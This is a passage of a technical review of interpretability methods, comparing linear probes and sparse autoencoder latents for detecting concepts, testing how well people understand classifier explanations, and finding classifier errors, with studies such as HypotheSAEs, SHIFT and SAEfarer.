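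Correcting the SAEs hardly changed detection, however. On four text classification datasets, including AG News, probes on 20 latents from the corrected SAEs had an average accuracy within one percentage point of probes on the originals for every model. The fault also probably does not explain the poor results of Kantamneni and colleagues, who used the public Gemma Scope and Llama Scope SAEs. For those SAEs, leaving out the dominant direction typically raises the measured reconstruction error by only 2–5%.

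### Faults in the datasets

The latents also led Kantamneni and colleagues to errors in their datasets, including CoLA, a standard collection of sentences labelled as grammatical or ungrammatical. One latent that seemed to detect bad grammar was active on sentences labelled as grammatical, such as "An example of these substances be tobacco." The researchers used three language models to label 1,000 sentences, and the majority label differed from CoLA's for 25% of them. Some of these differences may be the models' mistakes, since people in an earlier check disagreed with 13% of the labels.

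Many of the sentences that logistic regression on the raw activations confidently marked as ungrammatical were also mislabelled. On the sentences where the vote contradicted the original label, the single latent was the most accurate, followed by a probe on 128 latents and then logistic regression, probably because a detector with fewer weights is less able to fit the labelling errors. But all three had about the same accuracy over the whole test set, so the single latent must have done worse than the other two on the correctly labelled sentences.

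Another dataset contained texts by people and by ChatGPT. A latent with an AUC of 0.82 responded mainly to punctuation, and the researchers noticed that the ChatGPT texts more often ended with a full stop and the human texts with a space. They could have found this without an SAE, because the logistic regression probe also responded most strongly to punctuation when they ran it on 2.8 million tokens of other text.

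Bricken and colleagues found a similar flaw in their synthetic questions, where a latent for academic formatting instructions counted as evidence that a question was harmless. In both cases the latents were a convenient starting point because tools already existed for viewing the examples that activate them. A later section discusses whether latents help people find errors that nobody is looking for.

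### Accurate detectors with misleading names

A probe on SAE latents can be easier to read than one on raw activations, even when it is less accurate. *A Few Bad Neurons* (2026) trained both kinds to detect sycophancy, the tendency to tell users what they want to hear, in two Gemma-2 models. The SAE probe was less accurate, but almost all of its weight fell on a few latents, which an engineer can inspect one by one. The raw-activation probe spread small weights over thousands of entries.

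The labels on that list may still be wrong. Kantamneni and colleagues found a latent that recognised places in Italy with an AUC of 0.989, but its automatic label was "names of researchers and scientific authors". In this case, the high score helped show that the label was wrong.

A latent can also score well without detecting the intended concept. Three of the 113 tasks involved deciding whether an article belonged to a particular AG News class. The same latent was the best detector for all three, with AUCs of about 0.99, although its label described mathematical and programming notation. One latent can't represent three different news topics. The researchers concluded that it was responding to text length, which happened to differ between the positive and negative examples.

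A detector can succeed without representing the concept, as Shabalin and Piotrowski's tests on two-word phrases show. The negative examples contained only one of the two words. Neurons reached an average AUC of 0.988, yet in Gemma 3 4B the text that most strongly activated the chosen neuron almost never contained the phrase. For transcoder latents, the most strongly activating text contained the phrase in 75.6% of cases.

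Suppose a neuron has a value of 2 for "social security", 1 for "social media" and "airport security", and 10 for "pension". If the test set contains only the first three phrases, the AUC is a perfect 1. But the neuron responds far more strongly to "pension", so "social security" would be a misleading name for it. Looking at the inputs that activate the neuron, as suggested earlier for probes, would reveal the mistake if they come from ordinary text and not just the test set.

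## Which do people understand better?

A detector can be accurate and correctly named without helping anyone understand a classifier, so researchers have to show an explanation to people to find out whether it helps. No published experiment appears to have given people probe-based and SAE-based explanations of the same classifier and compared how well they understood it. Existing studies test one kind of explanation or another, and they measure quite different things.

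### What a study can ask people

Suppose an explanation of the basketball article includes a latent, shown through ten example articles. A researcher could ask people whether the ten articles have something in common, or ask them to name the latent and check whether different people choose similar names. The researcher could also hide the classifier's decision and ask people to predict it, or show it and ask whether it is wrong.

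Readers who do well on easier questions, such as recognising and naming a concept, may still fail at harder ones, such as predicting the classifier's choice. Suppose "match results" adds 3 to the Sports score, but a news agency's tag adds 4 to the World score and the explanation omits the tag. Every reader might recognise the match results and agree on the name, yet they would all predict Sports when the classifier chooses World.

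Noticing a classifier's mistake takes knowledge that the explanation may not provide. A reader who learns that a classifier labels any dog on snow a wolf can predict its output for those images, but needs to know what a husky looks like to notice that one of the "wolves" is a husky. Most people don't know enough about tissue samples to notice when one is misclassified.

People also find it easier to name a concept than to use it to predict a latent's activity. In Chiaburu and colleagues' small study of image latents, most participants correctly identified "branches" and "water". Their predictions of how active the two latents would be in different parts of new images correlated with the real values at only 0.51 and 0.63 on average.

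### Recognising and naming concepts

Many studies of newer concept methods ask people only about common themes or preferences. *Show and Tell* asked how far a set of images shared a common concept. *Local-Global Sparse Autoencoders for Multiscale Interpretability in Vision Models* (2026) used two surveys to ask 32 volunteers about the naming and composition of concepts. In one survey, they judged whether heatmaps highlighted a valid part of a named object, such as the tyres of a car. *Conceptualizing Embeddings* (2026) used three surveys of 21 to 23 people, who chose between explanations, selected concepts that fitted an image and rated descriptions. Parchami-Araghi and colleagues collected interpretability ratings for FaCT. People can do all these tasks without knowing what any classifier decided.

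In *ConEx*, Elisha, Barkan and colleagues (2026) set a harder task, following a protocol from the earlier work on ICE. They showed 58 people an image with one concept highlighted and asked them to find the same concept among five candidates, each represented by ten examples. Participants could choose up to three candidates or none. They also said whether each candidate was recognisable and, if so, described it in one or two words.

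The researchers converted the descriptions to word vectors and compared them. Descriptions of the same concept by different people should be similar, while descriptions of different concepts in a class should not.

| Method | Correct matches | Recognisable concepts | Similarity for the same concept | Similarity for different concepts |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| ACE | 58.5% | 49.5% | 0.41 | 0.34 |
| MCD | 34.3% | 62.3% | 0.47 | 0.39 |
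| ConEx | 72.1% | 70.5% | 0.52 | 0.28 |

Recognising a concept is not enough to understand it. People found the concepts from MCD, a method that can use several directions for one concept, at least as recognisable as those from ACE, the clustering method, but matched them correctly much less often.

This is also the closest thing to a comparison between naming concepts first and naming them afterwards. ConEx starts with names, which a language model supplies by listing typical attributes of each class. A segmentation model then finds these attributes in images, and a difference of means gives the CAV. ACE and MCD find concepts without names, as SAEs do.

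The result favours starting with names, but it may have little to do with the directions. ConEx's examples come from a model used to find a particular named part, so they are likely to resemble each other whatever the classifier has learned. The matching scores are also hard to interpret. Someone who picked three of the five candidates at random would include the right one 60% of the time, and the published protocol doesn't specify how answers with several picks were scored.

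In a separate survey, people rated ConEx's concept sets 8.3 out of 10 for clarity and 8.5 for how well they fitted the class. The survey did not rate any other method for comparison. A list such as "floppy ears" and "black nose" would probably score highly for golden retrievers even if the classifier mainly used the grass behind them.

### Predicting the classifier's decision

People often cite the captioned-picture experiment from the first section as evidence that concepts are easier to understand than saliency maps. Each of the 50 participants rated how important the picture and the caption were to one network, across six combinations of class and saliency method. They were about as likely to be very confident when wrong as when right.

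The original TCAV paper describes only participants who saw saliency maps, and the researchers themselves compared the TCAV scores with the known answer. *Human-Centered Concept Explanations for Neural Networks* later described people as almost always right when they saw concept scores, but the original experiment had no such group. The experiment shows that saliency maps can mislead people, but it does not test whether people understand CAVs.

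*What I Cannot Predict, I Do Not Understand* (Colin, Fel and colleagues, 2021) describes a more demanding test with 1,150 participants. In each of three rounds, people studied five images with the classifier's decisions and explanations, then predicted its decisions on seven new images without explanations. Showing explanations during the test could have given away the class.

Their measure of usefulness is a ratio:

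utility = accuracy after learning with explanations / accuracy after learning without them

There were three tasks, each with two classes, and six kinds of heatmap:

- *Husky or wolf:* the classifier relied on the background. People who learned without explanations predicted 62% of its decisions on average, compared with 82% for those who had seen heatmaps from Grad-CAM, a common attribution method. The utility was 1.34.
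- *Two families of leaves:* the classes were hard for non-experts to tell apart. The best heatmaps raised accuracy from 75% to 85%, a utility of 1.13.
- *Kit fox or red fox:* half of the classifier's decisions were wrong. None of the heatmaps improved on the 60% that people reached without explanations.

Heatmaps that did better on a deletion test of faithfulness were no more useful to people, and if anything were slightly less useful. Colin and colleagues suggest that heatmaps failed on the foxes because the highlighted parts of the two animals look alike. A map can show that the ears matter, but not whether their shape, size or colour does.

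A concept could supply that missing detail, but this study didn't test any concept methods. Colin and colleagues also cite an experiment on synthetic images, in which people tried to identify the features that biased a classifier. People given concept-based explanations or altered images did no better than people given no explanations.

*CRAFT* (2022) uses the same three tasks to test concepts from non-negative matrix factorisation and concludes that they are useful to people. *Sparks of Explainability* (2025) describes a version of this test in which people saw only the concepts, without maps of where they appeared. Two further experiments tested whether splitting broad concepts into narrower ones made them more meaningful. These studies are relevant to learned codes because CRAFT also learns its dictionary without labels, but they include neither probes nor SAEs.

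### Noticing when the classifier is wrong

Panousis and Marcos (2026), in *Clarity*, asked 50 people to judge, based on the concepts a classifier had used, whether its decision was right. Each person saw 30 images, along with the active concepts for each image and how much each concept contributed to the decision. They answered on a scale from −2 ("almost sure it's wrong") to 2 ("almost sure it's right"). A model's *trust* score was the average of these answers.

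Panousis and Marcos tested concept bottleneck models on photographs of birds, comparing concept scores from probes trained on human labels with scores from the similarity between CLIP's image and word vectors. Their measure, Clarity, is the harmonic mean of three numbers: the classifier's accuracy, the share of concepts that are inactive, and *precision*, the share of active concepts that human annotators also marked as present. Clarity is therefore low if any of the three is low.

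| Source of the concept scores | Accuracy | Active concepts out of 312 | Precision | Clarity |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Probes | 77.5% | about 11 | 54% | 0.72 |
| CLIP similarity | 83.2% | about 51 | 15% | 0.33 |

Clarity correlated with trust at 0.97, and precision alone at 0.94. The published statistics are consistent with a comparison of only eight models, so the difference between these two correlations means little. Accuracy correlated with trust at −0.47, which could easily be due to chance with so few models.

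But a reader can trust a classifier more while noticing fewer of its errors. Suppose a classifier classifies 60 of 100 images correctly. A reader who rates every decision 1 has an average trust of 1 but notices no errors. A reader who rates the 60 correct decisions 1 and the 40 wrong ones −1 notices every error, but has an average trust of only 0.2.

Panousis and Marcos argue that people can't reliably judge models with low Clarity, but they don't report how often anyone's judgement was correct. Concepts that look wrong could make people too suspicious. The CLIP-based model in the table classifies 83% of the images correctly, although most of its active concepts are absent from the images, according to the annotators. Someone who rejected every decision with implausible concepts would reject many correct ones.

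### How many concepts can a reader check?

An explanation also has to be short enough to use. In *Overlooked Factors in Concept-based Explanations*, Ramaswamy, Kim and colleagues (2022) recruited 125 people on Amazon Mechanical Turk to test explanations with 8, 16 or 32 concepts. For each of ten images, participants marked which concepts were present while a formula updated the scores of four scene classes. They then chose the class they thought the classifier had predicted. A fourth group saw ten example images for each class instead of concepts.

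| Explanation | Present concepts that people recognised | Median time per image | Correct predictions |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8 concepts | 71.7% | 17.4 seconds | 64.8% |
| 16 concepts | 61.0% | 27.5 seconds | 63.2% |
| 32 concepts | 56.8% | 46.2 seconds | 63.6% |
| Example images | not applicable | 11.6 seconds | 60.0% |

For the concept groups, the last column shows how often the formula chose the right class when given the concepts people marked. The researchers used only images for which correct marks would produce the right class, so all the errors came from people misjudging which concepts were present.

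With about 31 people per group, the standard error of the difference between the 8-concept group and the example-image group is about 7 percentage points. The observed difference of 4.8 points is therefore no evidence that concepts helped more than examples.

Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend showing no more than 32 concepts, mainly because of what people preferred. When people chose between explanations with 4, 8, 16, 32 and 64 concepts, where more concepts meant greater accuracy, 82% chose 8, 16 or 32 and only 6% chose 64. Participants' predictions were about equally accurate with 8 and 32 concepts, so the study doesn't identify a number beyond which people stop understanding the explanation. The participants also had little experience of machine learning, and an engineer looking for a fault might accept a longer list.

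How hard an SAE is to understand depends on how many latents a reader has to check for one decision. A dictionary with 6,144 latents can be manageable if only ten are active for an article. But the next article may activate ten others, so someone who reads 100 articles could meet up to 1,000 different latents. With 20 probes, the reader sees the same 20 names every time.

Some codes have far too many active latents to show anyone in full, such as those from the TopK SAEs for images that kept about 2,460 latents active at each position. Showing only the top ten is easy, but it can hide most of what contributed to the decision. If 50 latents each supply 2% of a class score, the top ten account for only 20%, and the display should give that figure.

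M-CBM avoids this by training a new classifier whose decisions depend mostly on about five concepts, but the explanation then describes that classifier instead of the original.

### Familiar words and unfamiliar examples

A probe gives readers a familiar word, such as "rock", and they are unlikely to ask what the probe's direction detects. Ramaswamy and colleagues found that what a direction detects depends heavily on the images used to define the concept. They explained the same scene classifier twice, using concept labels from two image collections, ADE20k and Pascal.

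For 32 concepts, the CAVs from the two collections had an average cosine similarity of only about 0.08. For "rock" it was −0.02. Yet each collection's CAVs detected their concepts well within that collection, with average AUCs of 0.92 and 0.88. Some of this dissimilarity may be noise, since support vector machine directions in the FastCAV experiments had a similarity of only 0.40 when only the random images changed. The collections also differ in content. Dogs, for example, appear in 12% of Pascal's images but only 0.5% of ADE20k's.

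The explanations also changed with the dataset. A simpler method fitted a logistic regression to predict the classifier's decisions from the human concept labels. Its main concepts for an ice hockey arena were "grandstand", "goal", "ice rink" and "scoreboard" with ADE20k, but "plaything" and "road" with Pascal. A method that names individual neurons gave very different names to 60 of the 123 neurons tested, including one it called "pool table" with one dataset and "horse" with the other.

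A reader who sees only one of these explanations cannot notice the problem. Ramaswamy and colleagues recommend using concept images that resemble the classifier's training data, but few image collections have concept labels.

They also found that many concepts are harder to detect than the classes they are supposed to explain. They measured this with normalised average precision, which is higher when a detector ranks images containing the target above the others, and is adjusted so that rare and common targets can be compared. The median was 7.6% for the concepts in Broden and 37.5% for the scene classes. For the CUB birds, it was 2.3% for the attributes and 65.9% for the species. The scene class "bathroom" scored 43.3%, while its five main concepts ranged from 39.9% for "toilet" to 9.6% for "screen door".

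If a network recognises bathrooms by first recognising toilets and showers, those concepts should be easier to learn than "bathroom". If they are harder to learn, that is a reason to doubt the explanation, but not proof that it is wrong. The class results came from a network trained to recognise the classes, while each concept had only a linear probe on another network's activations. Using activations from a network trained on scenes made no significant difference. A classifier could also use a concept that a linear probe detects poorly. In practice, an unreliable detector will often detect concepts that aren't there, so the reader will see them in the explanation.

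A latent takes more effort to interpret than a probe, but its ambiguity is easier to see. Readers shown ten images have to decide whether they show "wheels", "cars" or "shiny metal". They may disagree, but they can see that more than one answer is possible. If an automatic label replaces the images, readers can no longer see this ambiguity, just as with a probe, and the label may also be a poor guess.

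Readers of either kind of explanation need to see examples as well as a name. One advantage of a probe is that its labelled examples show what the researcher meant by the name, so readers can compare them with the inputs the probe responds to. They can't do this for a latent, because it has no intended meaning.

### Can a language model stand in for the reader?

Studies with people are slow, so researchers often use a language model instead of human judges. Several small studies suggest that this works fairly well for checking whether a name fits a latent.

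In *C2R* (2026), three people repeated the automatic test for 30 latents, each making 450 predictions about whether a latent was active. GPT-5-mini gave the same answer as they did 97.3% of the time, but its scores for the latents correlated with the human scores at only 0.74. This can happen if most predictions are easy, because the few disagreements then strongly affect which latents score higher.

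*From Input to Output* (2026) compared an automatic score with the judgements of two SAE researchers on 40 latents. The score matched each researcher's decision to pass or fail an interpretation more than 92% of the time, about as often as the two researchers agreed with each other. Specialists judged whether each interpretation was plausible, so the result may not apply to ordinary readers.

The evidence in *Route Sparse Autoencoder to Interpret Large Language Models* (2025) is weaker. GPT-4o and human raters put nearly the same percentages of 100 latents into categories such as "low" and "high". Similar percentages don't show that they agreed about each latent, though the individual scores mostly differed by less than 2 points.

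A language model can also do better at the task than people. The model that Chiaburu and colleagues used scored 0.66 on the "branches" latent and 0.88 on the "water" latent, while people averaged 0.51 and 0.63. Its scores may still rank latents in a useful order, but they overestimate how well people would do.

Automatic scores are much less reliable for testing whether explanations help someone predict a classifier's decisions. *ConSim* proposed an automatic test for text classifiers, in which a language model reads an explanation and then predicts the classifier's decisions on new texts. *Limitations of Automated Simulatability* (Poché, Jourdan and colleagues, 2026) repeated the test with new classifiers and confirmed the broad ranking. For example, concepts from a simple SAE did better than no explanation, and principal components did badly.

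They then found that the language models could do well without any explanation. The researchers had chosen texts so that the classifier was right about half of them, so a judge who always gave the true class would score 0.5. On several datasets, a language model that saw only the task and the class names scored above 0.7. It must have shared at least 40% of the classifier's errors, because the classifier's correct decisions could contribute at most 0.5 to the score and the other 0.2 had to come from its errors.

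Adding explanations usually changed the predictions only slightly. For short biographies of dentists, physicians and surgeons, one method described the dentist concept with words such as "Professor" and "Faculty", while the SAE gave "Dentistry" and "teeth". Both methods scored 0.712 on average. Explanations helped most with emotions that are easy to confuse, such as anger and annoyance, where the language model could not solve the task on its own.

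*ConSim* tries to prevent this shortcut by replacing the class names with labels such as "Class 1". Poché and colleagues tested this with deliberately useless explanations, in which each concept was just a class name. These scored higher than every real concept method, because a concept called "surgeon" reveals what "Class 1" stands for. A code with one latent per class has the same problem. They recommend including this baseline in future tests and using more of the classifier's mistakes.

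### Why the results can't be ranked

The percentages in the human studies look comparable, but they come from different tasks:

| Study | Explanation | Task | Best average result | Result from guessing |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Elisha and colleagues | Concepts from ConEx, ACE and MCD | Match a highlighted concept | 72% | Depends on the number of picks |
| Colin and colleagues | Heatmaps | Predict one of two classes | 85% | 50% |
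| Ramaswamy and colleagues | Human-labelled concepts or example images | Predict one of four classes | 65% | 25% |
| Panousis and Marcos | Concepts from bottleneck models | Judge whether the decision is right | Only average trust reported | Not applicable |

The 85% for heatmaps is 35 points above guessing, and the 65% for concepts is 40 points above it. The larger margin doesn't show that people understand concepts better, because the classifiers, images and number of classes also differed, and the studies share no condition that would allow a correction. None of the four studies includes an SAE. In SAE studies that use human judgements, people mostly judge whether a concept is recognisable or well named.

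A fair comparison would randomly assign people to probe-based explanations, SAE-based explanations, example images or no explanation, all for the same classifier. The probe and SAE explanations would need the same layout and the same number of concepts per decision. People would predict the classifier's new decisions without seeing explanations, then judge in a separate task whether its decisions were right, with its mistakes scored separately. If individual scores vary as much as they did in Ramaswamy and colleagues' study, with a standard deviation of about 25 points, detecting a 10-point difference with 80% probability would take about 100 people per group. The groups in that study and in Colin and colleagues' study had about 30 people each.

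## Which helps people find errors that nobody labelled?

A probe finds only concepts that someone has labelled, but an SAE might have a latent for a news agency's tag that nobody labelled. So researchers can accept that probes detect known concepts better and still defend SAEs as a way to discover unknown ones.

### Concepts as inputs and concepts as outputs

Peng, Movva and colleagues (2025), in *Position*, distinguish concept detection from discovery. In detection, a person supplies a concept for the method to look for, while in discovery the person supplies a question, such as what makes people click on a headline, and the method returns concepts. They call a concept "unknown" if nobody could have named it in advance as the answer, even if the concept itself is familiar, like surprise.

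SAEs probably do worse than other methods when the concept is known because their codes lose information and because there are many other ways to act on a named concept, including simply asking a language model. But unlike those methods, an SAE produces a list of candidate concepts. The list contains thousands of fairly narrow concepts, few enough for a computer to check each against the question.

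In one example, a language model wrote a couplet whose second line ended in "rabbit". A latent for "rabbit" was active before the second line began, which suggests that the model had planned the rhyme. A latent for animals in general would have been too broad to show this.

Peng and colleagues also argue that faulty latents can still be useful for discovery. Once a latent has led someone to suspect that surprise attracts clicks, they can label headlines for surprise and test the idea without the latent. A latent that misses a fifth of the surprising headlines is still useful for finding the idea, even though it detects surprise poorly.

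The argument explains why SAEs that do poorly at detection could still be good at discovery, but it doesn't show that they are. Peng and colleagues sorted results into detection and discovery only after the results were published, and one of the two main successes they cite is their own work.

### Turning latents into testable statements

That work is HypotheSAEs, which Movva, Peng and colleagues (2025), in *Sparse Autoencoders for Hypothesis Generation*, tested on texts with a known outcome, such as headlines and their click rates. It has three steps:

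1. Train a TopK SAE on text embeddings, which are vectors that a separate model computes for whole texts.
2. Predict the outcome from the code with an L1-penalised regression, and adjust the penalty until exactly 20 latents have non-zero weights.
3. Have GPT-4o compare ten texts that activate a latent strongly with ten that activate it weakly, and write a name. It writes three names, and the method keeps the one that best predicts which texts activate the latent strongly.

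Each name becomes a hypothesis, such as that headlines mentioning surprise get more clicks. GPT-4o-mini then marks which held-out texts have each named property, and a regression tests whether the marks predict the outcome. With 20 hypotheses, each must meet a Bonferroni-corrected threshold of p < 0.0025 (0.05/20).

Movva and colleagues also prove how much a bad name can cost. The *separation score* S is the difference between the average outcome with and without a property. For outcomes between 0 and 1,

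S(name) ≥ S(latent) − δ

δ = (1 − the lower of precision and recall) / (the lower share of texts without the named property or without the active latent)

If a latent has a separation score of 0.15, its name has precision and recall of 0.95, and 95% of texts lack each property, then δ is about 0.05 and the name keeps a score of at least 0.10. In practice, names are less accurate. On restaurant reviews, the best of ten names for a latent had a median F1 of 0.79, which would make δ at least 0.21. All but one of the significant headline hypotheses had a separation score below 0.21, so their guaranteed minimum would be below zero, which makes the test on held-out texts essential.

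The table shows how many of 20 hypotheses passed that test on each dataset. BERTopic clusters the embeddings into topics, NLParam names the neurons of a small network trained to predict the outcome, and HypoGeniC prompts a language model to propose hypotheses from labelled examples.

| Method | Headline clicks | Restaurant ratings | Party of US congressional speakers | Total of 60 | Cost for the speeches |
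|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HypotheSAEs | 15 | 15 | 15 | 45 | $1.29 |
| NLParam | 5 | 11 | 8 | 24 | $69.92 |
| BERTopic | 1 | 12 | 10 | 23 | $0.19 |
| HypoGeniC | 3 | 12 | 5 | 20 | $11.02 |

NLParam and HypoGeniC are slow, so on reviews and speeches they used only 20,000 training examples, while HypotheSAEs used 200,000 reviews and 114,000 speeches. But every method used the full training set of headlines, where HypotheSAEs had its largest lead.

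The count overstates how varied the findings are, since six of the 15 restaurant hypotheses concern bad service or staff behaviour. HypoGeniC also predicted the ratings slightly better (R² of 0.78 versus 0.76). But it did so partly through statements that nearly restate the rating, such as "expresses disappointment with the overall dining experience".

The congressional speeches give better evidence of discovery. An earlier study had listed 300 phrases that distinguish the parties, and these predicted a speaker's party with an AUC of 0.61. Movva and colleagues generated 100 hypotheses, of which 33 were significant, and adding those raised the AUC to 0.74. For instance, the phrase "oil companies" had indicated a Democratic speaker, and the corresponding hypothesis added that the speaker was criticising the companies.

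HypotheSAEs explains an outcome in a dataset. An engineer could use a classifier's mistakes as the outcome, with 1 for a wrong decision and 0 for a right one. The hypotheses would then describe which articles the classifier gets wrong, but they would not show what it computes, because the embeddings come from another model.

### Removing gender from a profession classifier

*Sparse Feature Circuits* (Marks, Rager and colleagues, 2024) examines the internals of a linear classifier trained on the language model Pythia-70M to tell professors from nurses in short biographies. All the professors in the training data were men and all the nurses were women, so a probe for "female" and a probe for "nurse" would have the same labels and therefore the same weights.

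The SHIFT method uses SAEs at several points in every layer. The researchers used gradients to estimate how much setting each latent to zero would affect the classifier, and identified 67 important latents. For each one, they read passages that activated it from a large general text collection and looked at which words it made more likely. They judged 55 of these latents irrelevant to profession, such as those that promoted female-associated language in biographies of women, and set them to zero.

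The test set had equal numbers of male and female professors and nurses. The gender column shows how often the classifier's output matched the person's gender, so 50% is ideal. The last column gives the lowest accuracy among the four groups.

| Method | Profession | Gender | Worst group |
|---|---|---|---|
| Original classifier | 61.9% | 87.4% | 24.4% |
| Concept bottleneck probing | 83.3% | 60.1% | 67.7% |
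| SHIFT | 88.5% | 54.0% | 76.0% |
| SHIFT, then retraining on the biased data | 93.1% | 52.0% | 89.0% |
| 55 neurons chosen with gender labels | 75.5% | 73.2% | 41.5% |
| 55 latents chosen with gender labels | 88.5% | 54.3% | 62.9% |
| Classifier trained on balanced data | 93.0% | 49.4% | 91.9% |

Concept bottleneck probing classifies an input by how similar its activation is to a set of concept vectors. SHIFT performed better than this method, and after retraining it came close to a classifier trained on balanced data. Marks and colleagues also planned to judge neurons by hand, but gave up because they could interpret almost none of them.

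SHIFT needed no examples labelled for gender. However, the researchers made the 55 judgements themselves, on a dataset they had built to contain a gender bias. The experiment shows that people who know about a bias can use latents to remove it, even when the training labels can't separate it from the task, but not that people who knew nothing about the bias would have noticed it. Gender is also one of the first things an auditor would check.

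### Searching a news classifier for mistakes

Kerrigan, Barr and Bertini (2026), in *Exploring Text Classification Models with Sparse Autoencoders*, built an interactive tool called SAEfarer for this kind of search. Their main example is a BERT classifier trained on AG News:

1. Run the articles through the classifier and store the activation of every token at one layer, a vector of 768 numbers.
2. Train a TopK SAE with 6,144 latents, of which eight are active for each token.
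3. For each latent, collect the articles in which at least one token activates it, and count their predicted and true classes in a table (a confusion matrix).
4. Rank the latents by the kind of mistake of interest, such as the share of these articles that the classifier labelled Business when they were really Sci/Tech.
5. Open a high-ranking latent, read its examples and see how the class probabilities change with its strength.

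One latent responded to sports statistics, and the classifier correctly assigned the Sports label to most of the articles that activated it. Another was associated with Sci/Tech articles that the classifier had mislabelled as Business.

The ranking gives weak and strong activations equal weight. One latent activated most strongly on examples about nuclear weapons and more weakly on examples about international conflict in general. The error rate for such a latent may therefore apply to a much broader concept than its top examples suggest.

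Five doctoral students who worked on interpretability or explainability each used the tool to explore the news classifier for 30 minutes. They rated its usability at 79 out of 100 on average, which counts as "good" on a standard scale, and generally found the rankings helpful. But some raised doubts about the SAEs because they couldn't interpret certain latents or reproduce their behaviour with their own text. One said the tool would be "limited by the quality of the SAEs". Kerrigan and colleagues accept that they could have tried more sizes and sparsity levels and used newer SAE designs.

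The students also wanted to see whole articles, because they often couldn't tell from a short excerpt whether the classifier or the original label was wrong. The pilot didn't measure whether anyone found a real fault, or whether they found it faster than they would have by reading misclassified articles. Kerrigan and colleagues point out that the rankings show correlation, not cause.

### Patterns that arise by chance

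Anyone who ranks thousands of latents by error rate will find some that look alarming by chance. If the news classifier misclassified 5% of articles at random, and each of the 6,144 latents were active in 20 articles, the chance that at least five of a given latent's articles were misclassified would be about 0.26%. About 16 latents would therefore have an error rate of 25% or more, five times the average, although none would be related to the mistakes. Someone reading the articles for these 16 would probably find a plausible explanation for some of them.

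Correcting for all 6,144 tests would require at least eight wrong articles out of 20, which would miss many real faults. Choosing a few latents on one set of articles and testing their names on another, as Movva and colleagues did, is usually better because the correction then covers only the names tested. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025) also combines a search over many learned concepts with formal statistical tests.

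A correlation can also be real but uninformative. If the classifier makes more mistakes on World articles than on others, every latent for wars or elections will have a high error rate. *Conditional Hypothesis Generation for LLM-Based Text Analysis with Researcher-Specified Covariates* (2026) extends HypotheSAEs to select latents while taking other variables into account. If the true class were one of those variables, a latent would have to predict mistakes among World articles, not just mark an article as World.

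### Do people notice a fault without a warning?

The most direct test used concept activation vectors instead of SAEs. In *Post hoc Explanations may be Ineffective for Detecting Unknown Spurious Correlation*, Adebayo, Muelly and colleagues (2022) planted a false cue in one class of the training images. The images were hand and knee X-rays and dog photographs, and the cue was a hospital tag, stripes or a blurred background. They counted a classifier as faulty if adding the cue to images of other classes switched its decision to the class trained with the cue more than 85% of the time.

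TCAV detected the tag and the stripes when the researchers tested for them, but it missed the blur even when they tested for it. When they tested only other concepts, the scores for faulty and sound classifiers did not differ significantly.

They also asked 200 people whether they would recommend a dog classifier for use, from 1 ("definitely not") to 5 ("definitely"). Some participants had a warning about possible false cues and others did not. These are the median ratings:

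| Explanation | Sound classifier, no warning | Sound classifier, warning | Faulty classifier, no warning | Faulty classifier, warning |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None | 4 | 3 | 4 | 4 |
| Saliency map | 4 | 4 | 3 | 3 |
| Influential training images | 3 | 3 | 3 | 3 |
| TCAV | 4 | 3 | 3 | 2 |

Adebayo and colleagues conclude that people rejected the faulty classifier only when they had both TCAV scores and a warning. Their rejection may partly reflect general suspicion, because among people who saw TCAV scores, the warning also lowered the rating of the sound classifier by a point.

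*Explainer Divergence Scores (EDS)* (2022) is more hopeful, arguing that some explanations of trained classifiers may reveal unknown false cues. It proposes a score for comparing kinds of explanation on this task. However, a measurable difference between two sets of explanations helps only if a person notices it and understands what it means.

The results of Adebayo and colleagues support the claim that a probe tests only for the concept it was trained on. They don't show that an SAE would have done better, because the study included no learned codes. Like a probe, an SAE would miss the hospital tag if none of the engineer's X-rays had one, because no latent for the tag would be active and nothing in the ranking would indicate it.

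### Finding faults without a code

Other methods besides SAEs can search without concept labels. Kantamneni and colleagues found that simple baselines could match SAEs at finding false cues and dataset faults. For example, an ordinary probe also revealed the punctuation in the ChatGPT texts. That probe had labels for the task, but nobody had labelled punctuation.

The same approach works for a classifier's mistakes. The engineer trains a probe to predict from the activation whether the classifier will be wrong, runs it on many new articles and reads the ones with the highest scores. The only labels needed are the class labels that show which of the classifier's predictions were wrong.

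The weakness of this approach is that one direction has to cover every kind of mistake. If agency tags cause some errors and financial terms in technology articles cause others, the highest-scoring articles will be a mixture, and a common cause may be hard to see. A code could separate the two groups. In Movva and colleagues' comparison, HypotheSAEs beat two simple approaches, clustering the texts and asking a language model. The comparison doesn't include a probe trained on mistakes, so it is still unclear how much an SAE adds to careful reading of a probe's top examples.

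### From a suspicious latent to a confirmed cause

The two methods work best in sequence, with an engineer using the autoencoder's code to find a candidate concept and labelled data to test it. In the ClassifSAE example, a latent for the news agency tag "(AFP) AFP" offered a possible explanation for why a classifier had put a basketball report under World, but nobody had tested whether the tag caused the mistake. An engineer could test this as follows.

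The engineer sets some articles aside, computes codes for the rest, and ranks the latents by how well they predict mistakes within each true class. The tag latent ranks near the top, and examples from across its activation range suggest the name "news agency tag".

*Confirm.* Someone records whether each article set aside has a tag, without seeing the latent's activations. Suppose the classifier misclassifies 30 of 200 sports articles with a tag and 10 of 200 without one. These error rates, 15% and 5%, differ by more than three standard errors, which is enough to pass the threshold corrected for 20 hypotheses.

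The engineer also trains a probe on these labels. If the probe detects tags that the latent misses, deleting only that latent would understate the effect.

To test whether the tag contributes to the errors, the engineer deletes it from the 30 misclassified articles and runs the classifier again. If this corrects 18 decisions, and deleting other words of the same length corrects only two, the tag contributed to most of these mistakes. When a concept is harder to edit out of a text, the engineer can erase it from the activation instead, using the ablation controls described earlier.

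None of the studies above carries out the whole sequence. Movva and colleagues searched and confirmed with labels but had no classifier to ablate, while Marks and colleagues searched and then ablated without first labelling each concept.

The search can still miss a cause that the SAE fails to reconstruct. On the headline data, the full code predicted clicks with an AUC 0.08 lower than the original embeddings did, so the code had lost some of the relevant information. To check a classifier for this problem, the engineer can train a probe to predict mistakes from the reconstruction error alone. If the probe succeeds on new articles, at least some information about the mistakes lies outside the code, and the engineer can then read the articles with the highest scores.
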